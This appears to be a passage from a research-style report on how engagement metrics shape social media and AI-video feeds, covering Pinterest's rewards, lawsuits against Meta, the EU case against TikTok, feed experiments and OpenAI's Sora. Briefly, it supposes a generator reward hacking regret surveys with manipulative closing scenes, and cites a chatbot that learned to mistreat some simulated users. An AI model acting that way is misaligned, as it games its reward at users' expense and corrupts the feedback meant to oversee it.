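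Weak predictions can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

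The wording of a survey affects what a platform rewards. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube tried to separate good videos from excellent ones with options that went up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former employees say that Facebook picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

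An app could use the same technique to predict regret. It could ask some users at the start of a visit whether they regretted the time they spent on the previous one, then train a model to recognise the clips that led to regret. The delay gives people a chance to reflect, but users who never return aren't asked. Some platforms already ask about the previous session, but the review includes no test of ranking by regret.

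Reward hacking can affect all these models. A generator rewarded for low predicted regret might learn to end each episode with a moving scene that makes the hour before it seem worthwhile. If users answered the survey while still moved by that scene, collecting more answers would only reinforce this behavior.

Buttons for rejecting a post provide another signal, although people rarely use them. On Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5 per cent as common as positive ones. But a model trained on simple negative feedback, such as closing a post with the X in its corner, raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. Organised groups can use the buttons to bury their opponents' posts, so some platforms limit how much such feedback counts.

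### Pinterest's early signs of return

Return visits come too late and too seldom to train on directly, so Pinterest, where people browse and save images, looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later visits. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the service on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

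The researchers trained a model to identify that 4 per cent from their behaviour on a single day. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, the model would pick out the regular user about 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

People who clicked more than usual were more likely to become regular users, apparently because they were also seeing more images. When the researchers measured clicks per image shown, relative to each person's own habits, more clicks predicted less future use. A light interest in many categories also predicted less use. Saving images and moving from one related image to the next still predicted more.

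Pinterest turned these findings into three rewards. The first adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation during the same visit, giving less weight to later ones. The second penalizes images that people open and close almost at once without doing anything useful afterwards. The third encourages recommendations that engage people outside their established interests.

| Reward added to the home feed | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
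|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for images closed at once | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Engagement with new interests | +0.1% | +0.15% |

The reward for later downloads and screenshots also increased weekly active users by about 0.1 per cent. These effects are small, but the experiments lasted only three to four weeks and started from a system that Pinterest had been improving for years.

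When Pinterest first launched the penalty, it counted any image closed in under a second as a quick closure. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention declining among less active users, who often did something useful after closing an image that quickly. The change also drew activity away from other parts of the app. Pinterest then cut the limit to half a second for these users, and the trend turned positive.

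A session counts as successful if the user does any one of several things, including searching or opening an image, so the measure is fairly easy to meet. Wang and colleagues report only statistically significant results, which leaves out whatever didn't work. Their evidence that saves lead to return visits is also a correlation. Someone planning a wedding saves many images and comes back often, but getting an idle visitor to save more may not bring them back, a problem known as the causal form of Goodhart's law.

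Pinterest's rewards measure engagement over a longer period, which helps against clickbait but not against an unwanted habit. The company didn't ask users whether they were glad they came back. The researchers call the path from one related image to the next a "rabbit hole" and treat a deeper one as a sign of success.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

In thousands of American lawsuits, young people, school districts and states allege that social media companies designed their apps to keep children using them compulsively. The plaintiffs blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which supplies new posts as long as someone keeps scrolling. The companies deny the allegations. By early November 2026, the main cases and the European Commission's case against TikTok were at very different stages.

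| Case | Stage | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury verdict in March; Meta has appealed | Negligence; $6 million in damages |
| Two teenagers against four companies, Los Angeles | Settled before a verdict | No finding |
| New Mexico against Meta | Jury verdict in March, judge's ruling in August; Meta says it will appeal the ruling | $375 million for misleading consumers; $567 million for a public nuisance |
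| US states against Meta | Settled in August | Up to $17.1 billion; no admission of wrongdoing |
| European Commission against TikTok | Preliminary findings in February, July and November | No final decision or fine |

The Los Angeles verdict is the most direct judgment on design. In June the trial judge declined to overturn it (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026) and refused a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The verdict concerned one person's injuries and did not make it unlawful to rank by watch time.

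The $6 million award equals about 16 minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. But 3,000 awards of that size would total $18 billion, so the verdict matters mainly as a sign of how the remaining cases might go. The companies have since avoided another such verdict. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that Snap settled the second Los Angeles trial on 2 November, after the other defendants had settled, and that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. A settlement shows what a company will pay to avoid the risk of a trial, but it doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

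New Mexico tried its case in two parts. In March a jury found that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were for young people. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that they were a public nuisance and compared their effects to pollution from a factory, as Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, report. (A $25 billion penalty that another New Mexico case produced in October concerned data privacy and hate speech, not addictive design.)

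The judge limited minors in the state to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, though Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) notes that he set no deadline for Meta to introduce the measures. He did not order changes to the recommendation algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he repeatedly cited the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users publish.

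Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day. Once a teenager reaches that limit, a more gripping feed earns Meta nothing extra from her that month, but Meta's incentive to show gripping clips to everyone below the limit is unchanged.

The settlement with the states has stricter limits. WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that minors get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts these limits. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) reports that the court has approved the agreement. The maximum payment, spread over ten years, is about 0.9 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year, so the limits may affect its decisions more than the payment.

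Meta owes about $5 billion of the payment only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations, in which case Meta's daily limit also falls to one hour. This condition addresses an obstacle to changing a metric, because a company that restrains its own feed may lose teenagers to a competitor. It also gives Meta a way to avoid the extra payment if its rivals don't join.

The settlement's default settings will probably affect teenagers more than its optional ones. It hides like counts on their accounts by default, but they have to opt in to a feed without personalised recommendations. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Most teenagers will therefore probably keep the personalised feed.

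Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report criticism that the agreement does not restrict infinite scroll. The agreement requires an independent auditor with access to Meta's raw data, who could check whether its limits work. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told them that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

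Independent audits are especially useful because lawsuits can discourage companies from studying themselves. The New Mexico jury punished Meta partly for hiding what it knew about risks to children. Other companies might respond by disclosing more, or by doing less research that could be used against them in court. Companies that did less research would also be less likely to notice when a metric had drifted.

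### The Commission's case against TikTok

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this for infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It argued that constant new videos put users into "autopilot mode", which resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

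TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* explains that TikTok can reply to the preliminary finding and that the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before making a final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual worldwide turnover. The maximum would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped to reach in 2025.

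The threat gives TikTok a reason to change its design before any final decision, but the company may gain more by contesting the case if the features are profitable enough. The Commission's evidence will also matter. Its spokesman said that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. That figure doesn't show how much of the time they would rather have spent elsewhere, or how much infinite scroll adds to it.

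Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) reports that the European Commission added preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July. On 6 November the Commission addressed the recommender in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which describes a loop in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed shows them. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

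The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole effect", the same phrase Pinterest's researchers use for something they reward. Counting saves does not distinguish a long path through pictures of kitchens from one through pictures of very thin bodies. If the Commission's view prevails, TikTok will have to distinguish between such paths, which none of the engagement measures described here can do.

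## Field experiments on recommender users

Engagement logs don't record whether people are glad they saw something, but researchers can ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Their study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, was published in PNAS Nexus in 2025.

Between 11 and 27 February 2023, each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, and some repeated the exercise up to three times. Because people choose whom to follow, comparing the two feeds helps separate the algorithm's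 effect from that of their own choices.

For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see more like it on Twitter. A yes scored 1, indifference 0 and a no −1. They also rated their anger, reported here on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Average rating or share | Time-ordered feed | Engagement feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted tweets like this, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
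| Wanted tweets like this, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets only | 1.04 | 1.19 | +0.38 |
| Tweets hostile to the other political side, as a share of all tweets | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's selection. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, is roughly 0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, so the advantage could be close to zero. Among political tweets, they preferred the time-ordered selection, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.31 standard deviations. The engagement feed also made people feel slightly happier overall, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

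The engagement feed's political tweets still averaged 0.47, so people wanted them more often than not. But they disliked the algorithm's choice among political tweets, which favoured angry ones. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted in general and a misleading one for politics, and a single figure for how well it tracks audience value would hide that difference.

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service than a time-ordered feed did. Together with the audit, this suggests that a ranking can increase use substantially while giving people almost no more of what they say they want.

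The audit may understate the algorithm's influence. People often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn to write what earns engagement, so the algorithm had partly shaped the time-ordered feed too. On the other hand, participants answered a survey about every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey.

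### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same answers. They pooled each participant's tweets, an average of about 18 different ones, and kept the ten with the highest stated preference, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement feed, this feed contained less anger and partisanship, and readers felt happier and less angry.

A drawback was that nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side became rarer, while hostility towards the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement feed. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

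A left-wing reader might say she wants to see an insulting tweet about conservatives and feel indifferent to a polite one by a conservative. Ranking by stated preference would show her the insult, and a better survey would not change this, because she answered truthfully. Audience value can therefore conflict with what is good for people outside the audience. Platforms that rank by predicted survey answers, as several already do, could acquire the same bias.

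As a partial remedy, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Ties were common because readers had only three possible answers. This tie-breaking greatly reduced hostility and avoided the shift towards the reader's own side. It did not lower stated preference, because it chose only among tweets the reader had rated equally.

This part of the study was exploratory and used a tiny pool of tweets, about half of which had been selected because they scored well on predicted engagement. Twitter can choose from thousands of tweets, which might include respectful ones from opponents that readers would welcome.

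### Changing feeds for weeks or months

The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. Four field experiments changed people's feeds for longer and mostly measured political attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a time-ordered feed during the 2020 American election. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the time-ordered one.

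The other two experiments used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without the platforms' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down on X. *Science* published a later version in 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new ranking methods, three of them from a competition among researchers, on Facebook, Reddit and X.

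All four studies measured affective polarisation or something similar. Affective polarisation is the difference between how people feel about their own party's supporters and how they feel about the other party's. It is often measured with a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Experiment | People and dates | Change to the feed | Effect on use | Effect on feelings about the parties |
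|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | More than 20,000 users on each platform; three months in late 2020 | Time order replaced the algorithm | Large fall in time and activity | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 users; about seven weeks, July to September 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | On: +0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25); off: −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) | None detected |
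| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 users; ten days each, summer 2024 | Fewer hostile posts, or more | None detected | Warmth towards the other party: +2.1 degrees with fewer (0.2 to 4.1), −2.5 with more (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users; September 2024 to February 2025 | Five rankings meant to reduce hostility or add news | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations |

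Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to score every political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed. A browser extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week either moved hostile posts far down the feed or added extra ones. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger while scrolling, by 5.1 points out of 100 (2.4 to 7.7). In a survey after the experiment, their emotions did not differ detectably from the control group's.

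The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five rankings. Two reordered posts to favour qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes or that a language model predicted would interest both parties. The last added news from 95 reliable sources. The main result, which averages all five, has a p-value below 0.05, and the true reduction in polarisation could be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.054 standard deviations. The comparable change in the gap between the parties on the feeling thermometer was 1.5 degrees.

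Both teams compare their results with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year. An effect of 1.5 degrees therefore equals about two and a half years of widening. This comparison makes a small effect sound large, because each year's rise is also small. It isn't evidence that a different feed would have prevented those years of polarisation.

The effects on use were also small. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, or about 19 seconds, though the extension counted only time on a computer. The increase was statistically significant (p < 0.01), and four of the five rankings seemed to raise time on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can sometimes do better for society without losing engagement. Time on Facebook fell, however, which fits better with the assumption that such improvements reduce engagement.

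### Large changes in feeds, small changes in attitudes

The experiment by Guess and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that feeds drive polarisation. People given a time-ordered feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw noticeably different posts, but their political attitudes did not detectably change in three months. Other parts of the same project reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, also without detectable effects on attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess, concludes that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation.

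One reply is that replacing the algorithm changes several things at once. On Facebook, the time-ordered feed contained fewer uncivil posts but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. If seeing fewer uncivil posts softened people's attitudes and the other changes hardened them, the average could have stayed the same. Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile posts, which may be why they found an effect with far fewer participants.

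Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation, that an algorithm's effects can persist after someone switches it off. Their experiment could test this because about a quarter of the participants had been using X's time-ordered feed beforehand. When these people switched to the algorithmic feed, their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). When people who had been using the algorithmic feed left it, their views did not change. The published p-value for that group implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out an equal shift in the other direction.

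The accounts people followed probably explain part of this. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts and political activists, and people newly exposed to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing even without the algorithm. At the end of the experiment, the researchers checked the time-ordered feeds of a few hundred participants. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had stayed off it (2.6 to 15.5).

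This is good evidence that switching an algorithm off doesn't reveal all its effects. But people who choose a time-ordered feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control, and may respond differently to the same posts. The direction of the shift is also specific to X in 2023, since another platform's algorithm might favour other posts or none in particular.

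Lasting effects can't explain the whole pattern. Even people who switched to the algorithm for the first time did not become detectably more polarised, so there was no change to persist. The authors suggest that feelings about the parties are too settled to move much in a few weeks, whereas views on a current event are easier to influence.

The results are more consistent than they appear. For people who switched to the algorithm, the interval for a combined measure of partisanship and polarisation runs from about −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations, which would include an effect as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The disagreement is mostly about whether effects of that size matter. None of the experiments supports the idea that a feed can transform an average adult's feelings about the parties within months.

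Some critics distrust the Meta results because of the company's involvement. Meta collaborated on and funded the earlier research, according to a collection of expert reactions from Science Media Centre Spain, and Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, praises browser extensions for removing the need for a platform's approval. A platform can also change its algorithm during a study, whether or not it is a partner. But Gauthier and colleagues worked independently of X and also found no change in polarisation, so Meta's role is unlikely to fully explain the Meta results.

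A bigger problem is that averages can hide effects on a small share of users. If a feed shifted one user in 50 by half a standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably would take about 157,000 people in each group, far more than any of these experiments had. Every test in the table would have missed the behaviour of Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to mistreat 2 per cent of its simulated users.

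Like Facebook's tests of its 2018 ranking, these experiments couldn't detect changes in what people choose to post. Stray and colleagues think their rankings would do more good if a platform applied them to everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have reason to write differently. That is plausible, although people could also learn to imitate whatever the language models reward.

Political attitudes are a poor measure of a feed's value to its audience. A feed could waste an hour of someone's day without changing her opinion of the other party.

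### Time spent and time wanted

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a more direct measure, asking participants whether, in the previous two weeks, they had learned something useful on each platform, felt a meaningful connection, been negatively affected by something, or seen something bad for the world. Across the five rankings, participants' combined answers were 0.038 standard deviations worse than the control group's (p < 0.01), even though polarisation had fallen and time on X had risen.

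The ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes did worst, at −0.068 and −0.064. News is often upsetting, and both rankings added posts from accounts that participants had not chosen to follow. The ranking that favoured constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation without a significant loss. Northwestern University (2026) describes a similar result from a two-month experiment in which researchers demoted toxic posts and people who post very often. Users saw less toxic material and enjoyed the platform just as much. Removing unpleasant posts may therefore be safer for viewers than adding posts meant to benefit them.

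ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to measure how rude and hostile posts affect engagement and welfare. Hiding such posts reduced the time people spent, so toxic posts can be good for business.

Economists have tested whether people want to spend as much time on apps as they do. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used a phone app to record the screen time of about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks in 2020, they paid a randomly chosen group to cut its use of a set of apps including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent.

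In the first three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had been paid still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others. Over the next three weeks, they used them 12 minutes a day less. If earlier use had no effect on later use, the difference should have disappeared when the payments stopped. Its slow decline suggests that using these apps today increases the wish to use them tomorrow. The simulations of influence incentives had to assume this effect, and a system that earns more when people form habits could exploit it.

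Another group was not paid but could use the app to set daily limits for themselves, which took effect the next day. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. People whose plans and impulses did not conflict would gain nothing from such limits, so this is behavioural evidence for the two selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. It also answers the objection that surveys only record the habits people wish they had, because these people set limits and cut their use.

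From both results, Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model as well as the data, and the experiment took place in the first months of the pandemic, when people were unusually dependent on their phones. Even with these caveats, an estimate this large suggests more than occasional regret.

The 31 per cent figure is also an average over all use, while a platform trying to raise watch time is interested in the extra minutes it can gain. The figure for those minutes could be very different. If people first watch what they came for and then drift into other videos, most of the extra time an algorithm can gain will be drift, but less of it will be if the algorithm helps them find better videos. We can't tell from the average which is more common.

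A person with perfect self-control might also use an app she wishes nobody had invented. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was 59 dollars for TikTok and 47 for Instagram. Economists would usually infer that the apps were worth at least that much to the students.

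The researchers then asked students about deactivating the accounts of everyone at their university, including their own. On average, users were willing to pay $28 to have everyone off TikTok for a month and $10 to do the same for Instagram.

The two answers are consistent if being the only person absent from TikTok is worse than either everyone using it or nobody using it. If a student gives both average answers, and a month in which nobody has TikTok counts as zero, then a month in which everyone uses it is worth −28 dollars to her. A month in which everyone but her uses it is worth −87 dollars. She therefore keeps her account, which makes her 59 dollars better off than leaving alone, and TikTok would record her as a loyal user.

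The exact sums may not apply elsewhere, because college students share a social life to an unusual degree and few people have ever experienced a month in which everyone around them left an app. The finding still weakens the argument that users who return must be benefiting. It also shows a limitation of ordinary A/B tests, which change the app for some users while their friends stay on it. Such tests can show that people are worse off leaving alone, but they can't detect whether everyone would benefit from leaving together.

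### What carries over to generated media

In all of these experiments, people had made the posts. The researchers reordered the posts, removed some or added others, usually for weeks and at most for six months. None of the experiments let a system make new items and learn from how users responded.

The studies of habit and collective traps probably apply best to generated media, because they measured the use of whole apps regardless of content. People can form a habit of opening an app for generated clips as easily as for filmed ones. The collective trap may weaken if every viewer gets different clips, since nobody can feel left out for missing a clip that only one person has seen. It would return once people began sharing their clips or appearing in one another's.

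A developer who distrusts watch time might train a generator on users' stated preferences instead, but the Twitter audit suggests that the generator would then learn users' bias toward their own side. It could write a partisan reader as many insults as she approves of, or it could write the courteous opposing arguments that were missing from Milli and colleagues' small pool of tweets. Which it learned to write would depend on details as minor as how the reward treated ties.

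The sizes of the political effects do not carry over to other settings, and the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that extrapolation would be unreliable even within one platform. Cutting exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent warmed people's feelings by 2.1 degrees, while raising it by 23 per cent cooled them by 2.5 degrees. Per post, the increase appears to have had more than four times the effect of the cut. The confidence intervals are wide enough for the true effects to be proportional, but the results are compatible with a very wide range of predictions about what would happen if exposure doubled.

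The experiments provide even less evidence about video. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge left uncaptioned photos and videos in place because the ranking methods needed text. The attitudes researchers measured were mostly political, and two of the four experiments changed feeds only on computers. Generators, however, are most likely to fill entertainment feeds on phones.

A direct test would show one group of viewers clips from an unmodified generator and another group clips from a copy trained on watch time, with the same ranking software for both. Each group would need its own copy, because if both used one generator that kept learning, the first group's clips would soon reflect what the second had watched. The measured difference between the groups would then shrink towards zero, whatever effect the training had.

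The researchers could ask viewers the next day whether they were glad to have seen particular clips, and let them set limits on their future use. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in the answers, they would need about 6,300 people in each group, fewer than Guess and colleagues recruited on either platform. At the end, they could move the second group back to the unmodified generator to see whether its habits lasted, as the experiments on X suggest they might.

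## What is known of feeds of AI-generated video

Meta and OpenAI have each had the video generator and the feed with viewers which that test requires. In September 2025, both launched feeds that carried only AI-generated video. Meta added its feed, Vibes, to the Meta AI app, while OpenAI built a separate app called Sora.

Vibes and Sora both worked much like TikTok, except that every clip was AI-generated. Vibes users can create a clip from scratch or remix one from the feed, then add music and change the style. They can also send clips to friends or post them on Instagram and Facebook, according to Kumari (2026) in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) describes Sora's feed as a vertical series of ten-second clips with likes, comments and remixes. Sora's best-known feature, cameos, let people scan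 their faces and appear in their own or other users' clips.

Both feeds belong under ranking AI-made media in the earlier table of four arrangements. A person asks for each clip, and the audience's response affects who sees it. Remixing adds a slower feedback loop, because a popular clip reaches more people who might copy it. Successful ideas can therefore multiply even if the generator never changes.

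It is not known whether either company also trained its generator on viewing data. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) mentions training on "large-scale video data" but doesn't specify whether the data included viewers' responses. Meta's statements about Vibes concern how people make and share clips. Neither feed can therefore be used as evidence of how training a generator on engagement affects its audience.

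### How OpenAI ranked the clips

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes a feed ranking meant to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and to put clips from a user's connections ahead of clips from strangers. Users could tell the algorithm what they were in the mood for. Parents could turn off personalisation and control continuous scrolling for teenagers.

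| Source of the signal | What OpenAI said it might use |
|---|---|
| The user's activity on Sora | Posts, follows, likes, comments, remixes and general location |
| The user's ChatGPT account | Chat history, unless the user turned this off |
| Responses to the clip | Views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less like it |
| The clip's author | Number of followers, other posts and past engagement |
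| Safety checks | Whether the clip broke the rules or was unsuitable |

Most of these signals are ordinary engagement data. The list gives examples and may be incomplete, but nothing on it resembles the six-month satisfaction test that Altman proposed at the launch, when he warned about slop feeds.

Remixes are the signal that best fits OpenAI's stated aim, since making a new version of a clip takes more effort than watching one. But the number of remixes can also be a poor measure of what people value. A joke with an obvious place for the user's own face may get more remixes than a beautiful short film that nobody knows how to improve. OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave each signal, so it is unclear whether a remix counted for much more than a view.

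The company also said it might remove low-quality clips made mainly as engagement bait. Sora's generator made every post, so OpenAI could block some harmful clips before they were made, which a platform that accepts uploads can't do. Bait is harder to recognise in advance, because a request for a kitten on a railway line could come from someone chasing likes or from someone telling a story.

Encouraging people to create also takes more computing power than encouraging them to watch. A thousand people can watch one stored clip without any new video being generated, but if 100 of them remix it, the generator has to make 100 more clips. The more OpenAI's ranking succeeded in encouraging people to create, the more computing power the app needed.

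### Downloads and users

Sora reached the top of Apple's download chart within three days, with more than 164,000 downloads, although it was invitation-only. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated more than 8 million downloads in the last quarter of 2025, according to Fudan University. Another firm, Appfigures, estimated that monthly downloads fell by two-thirds, from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February (iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*).

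Downloads can fall even if people keep watching, because an app that kept every user would still get fewer downloads once most interested people had installed it. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that Sora had about 5 million monthly users, compared with 2 billion for TikTok. Even the Sora figure includes anyone who opened the app once in a month. A retention rate would be much better evidence of whether the feed held people's interest, but none of these estimates is one.

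Meta has disclosed less about Vibes. In early 2026 it began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, citing "strong early traction" but giving no user numbers. It also reported that people had generated three times as much content in the Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today points out that this comparison is misleading, because Vibes did not exist a year earlier.

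Meta said that people were sending many Vibes clips directly to friends. It planned to test a subscription for those who wanted to make more clips than the free version allowed. It is unclear how the app has performed since February 2026.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app, and withdrew it on 26 April. A spokesperson quoted in Hello! gave a partial explanation that began "As we focus and compute demand grows". The research team would keep working on simulating the physical world, which OpenAI hoped would help robots.

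Other reports support this account. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a shortage of computing power across the leading AI companies. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had recently told staff that the company was concentrating on productivity, particularly for businesses. Investors also expected OpenAI to go public, which gave it a reason to cut unprofitable products.

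Sacra estimates that Sora cost $15 million a day to run, at about $1.30 a clip, which implies about 11.5 million clips a day. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3.3 million public Sora clips over 54 days between February and April, or about 61,000 a day. For Sacra's total to apply to those months, users would have had to make nearly 190 clips for every one they published. Usage may have been much higher in the autumn, but the estimate is probably too high for Sora's last months.

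Sora could have lost money even if each clip had cost far less. At $1.30 each, the public clips from those 54 days alone would have cost $4.3 million. Appfigures estimates that in-app purchases brought in $2.1 million over the app's life, though that figure may leave out other income.

Legal trouble probably mattered less. Users made deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Robin Williams, and the daughters of both men publicly asked them to stop. OpenAI restricted videos of public figures after families and an actors' union protested, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). It also had to rename the cameos feature after losing a court case to a company called Cameo.

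In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora and invest a billion dollars in OpenAI. The deal would have eased at least some of the copyright problems, but it collapsed when OpenAI closed the app, before any money had changed hands.

In July 2026 Altman said that he had deliberately got himself addicted to TikTok while OpenAI was developing Sora, then deleted the app after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. According to the headline of *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI closed Sora "for the same reason", but the article itself attributes the closure to Sora using too much computing power. OpenAI's statements about the closure do not mention Altman's six-month test, although the announcement came almost exactly six months after the launch.

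Cost and strategy therefore best explain the closure, and weak demand probably made the decision easier. OpenAI also ended developers' access to the model and dropped plans for video in ChatGPT (Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026)). If OpenAI had been unhappy only with its feed, it could have kept selling access to the model. The closure suggests that AI video did not earn enough to justify its cost to OpenAI in 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would watch a free feed of such video for hours.

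### A viewer who preferred Vibes

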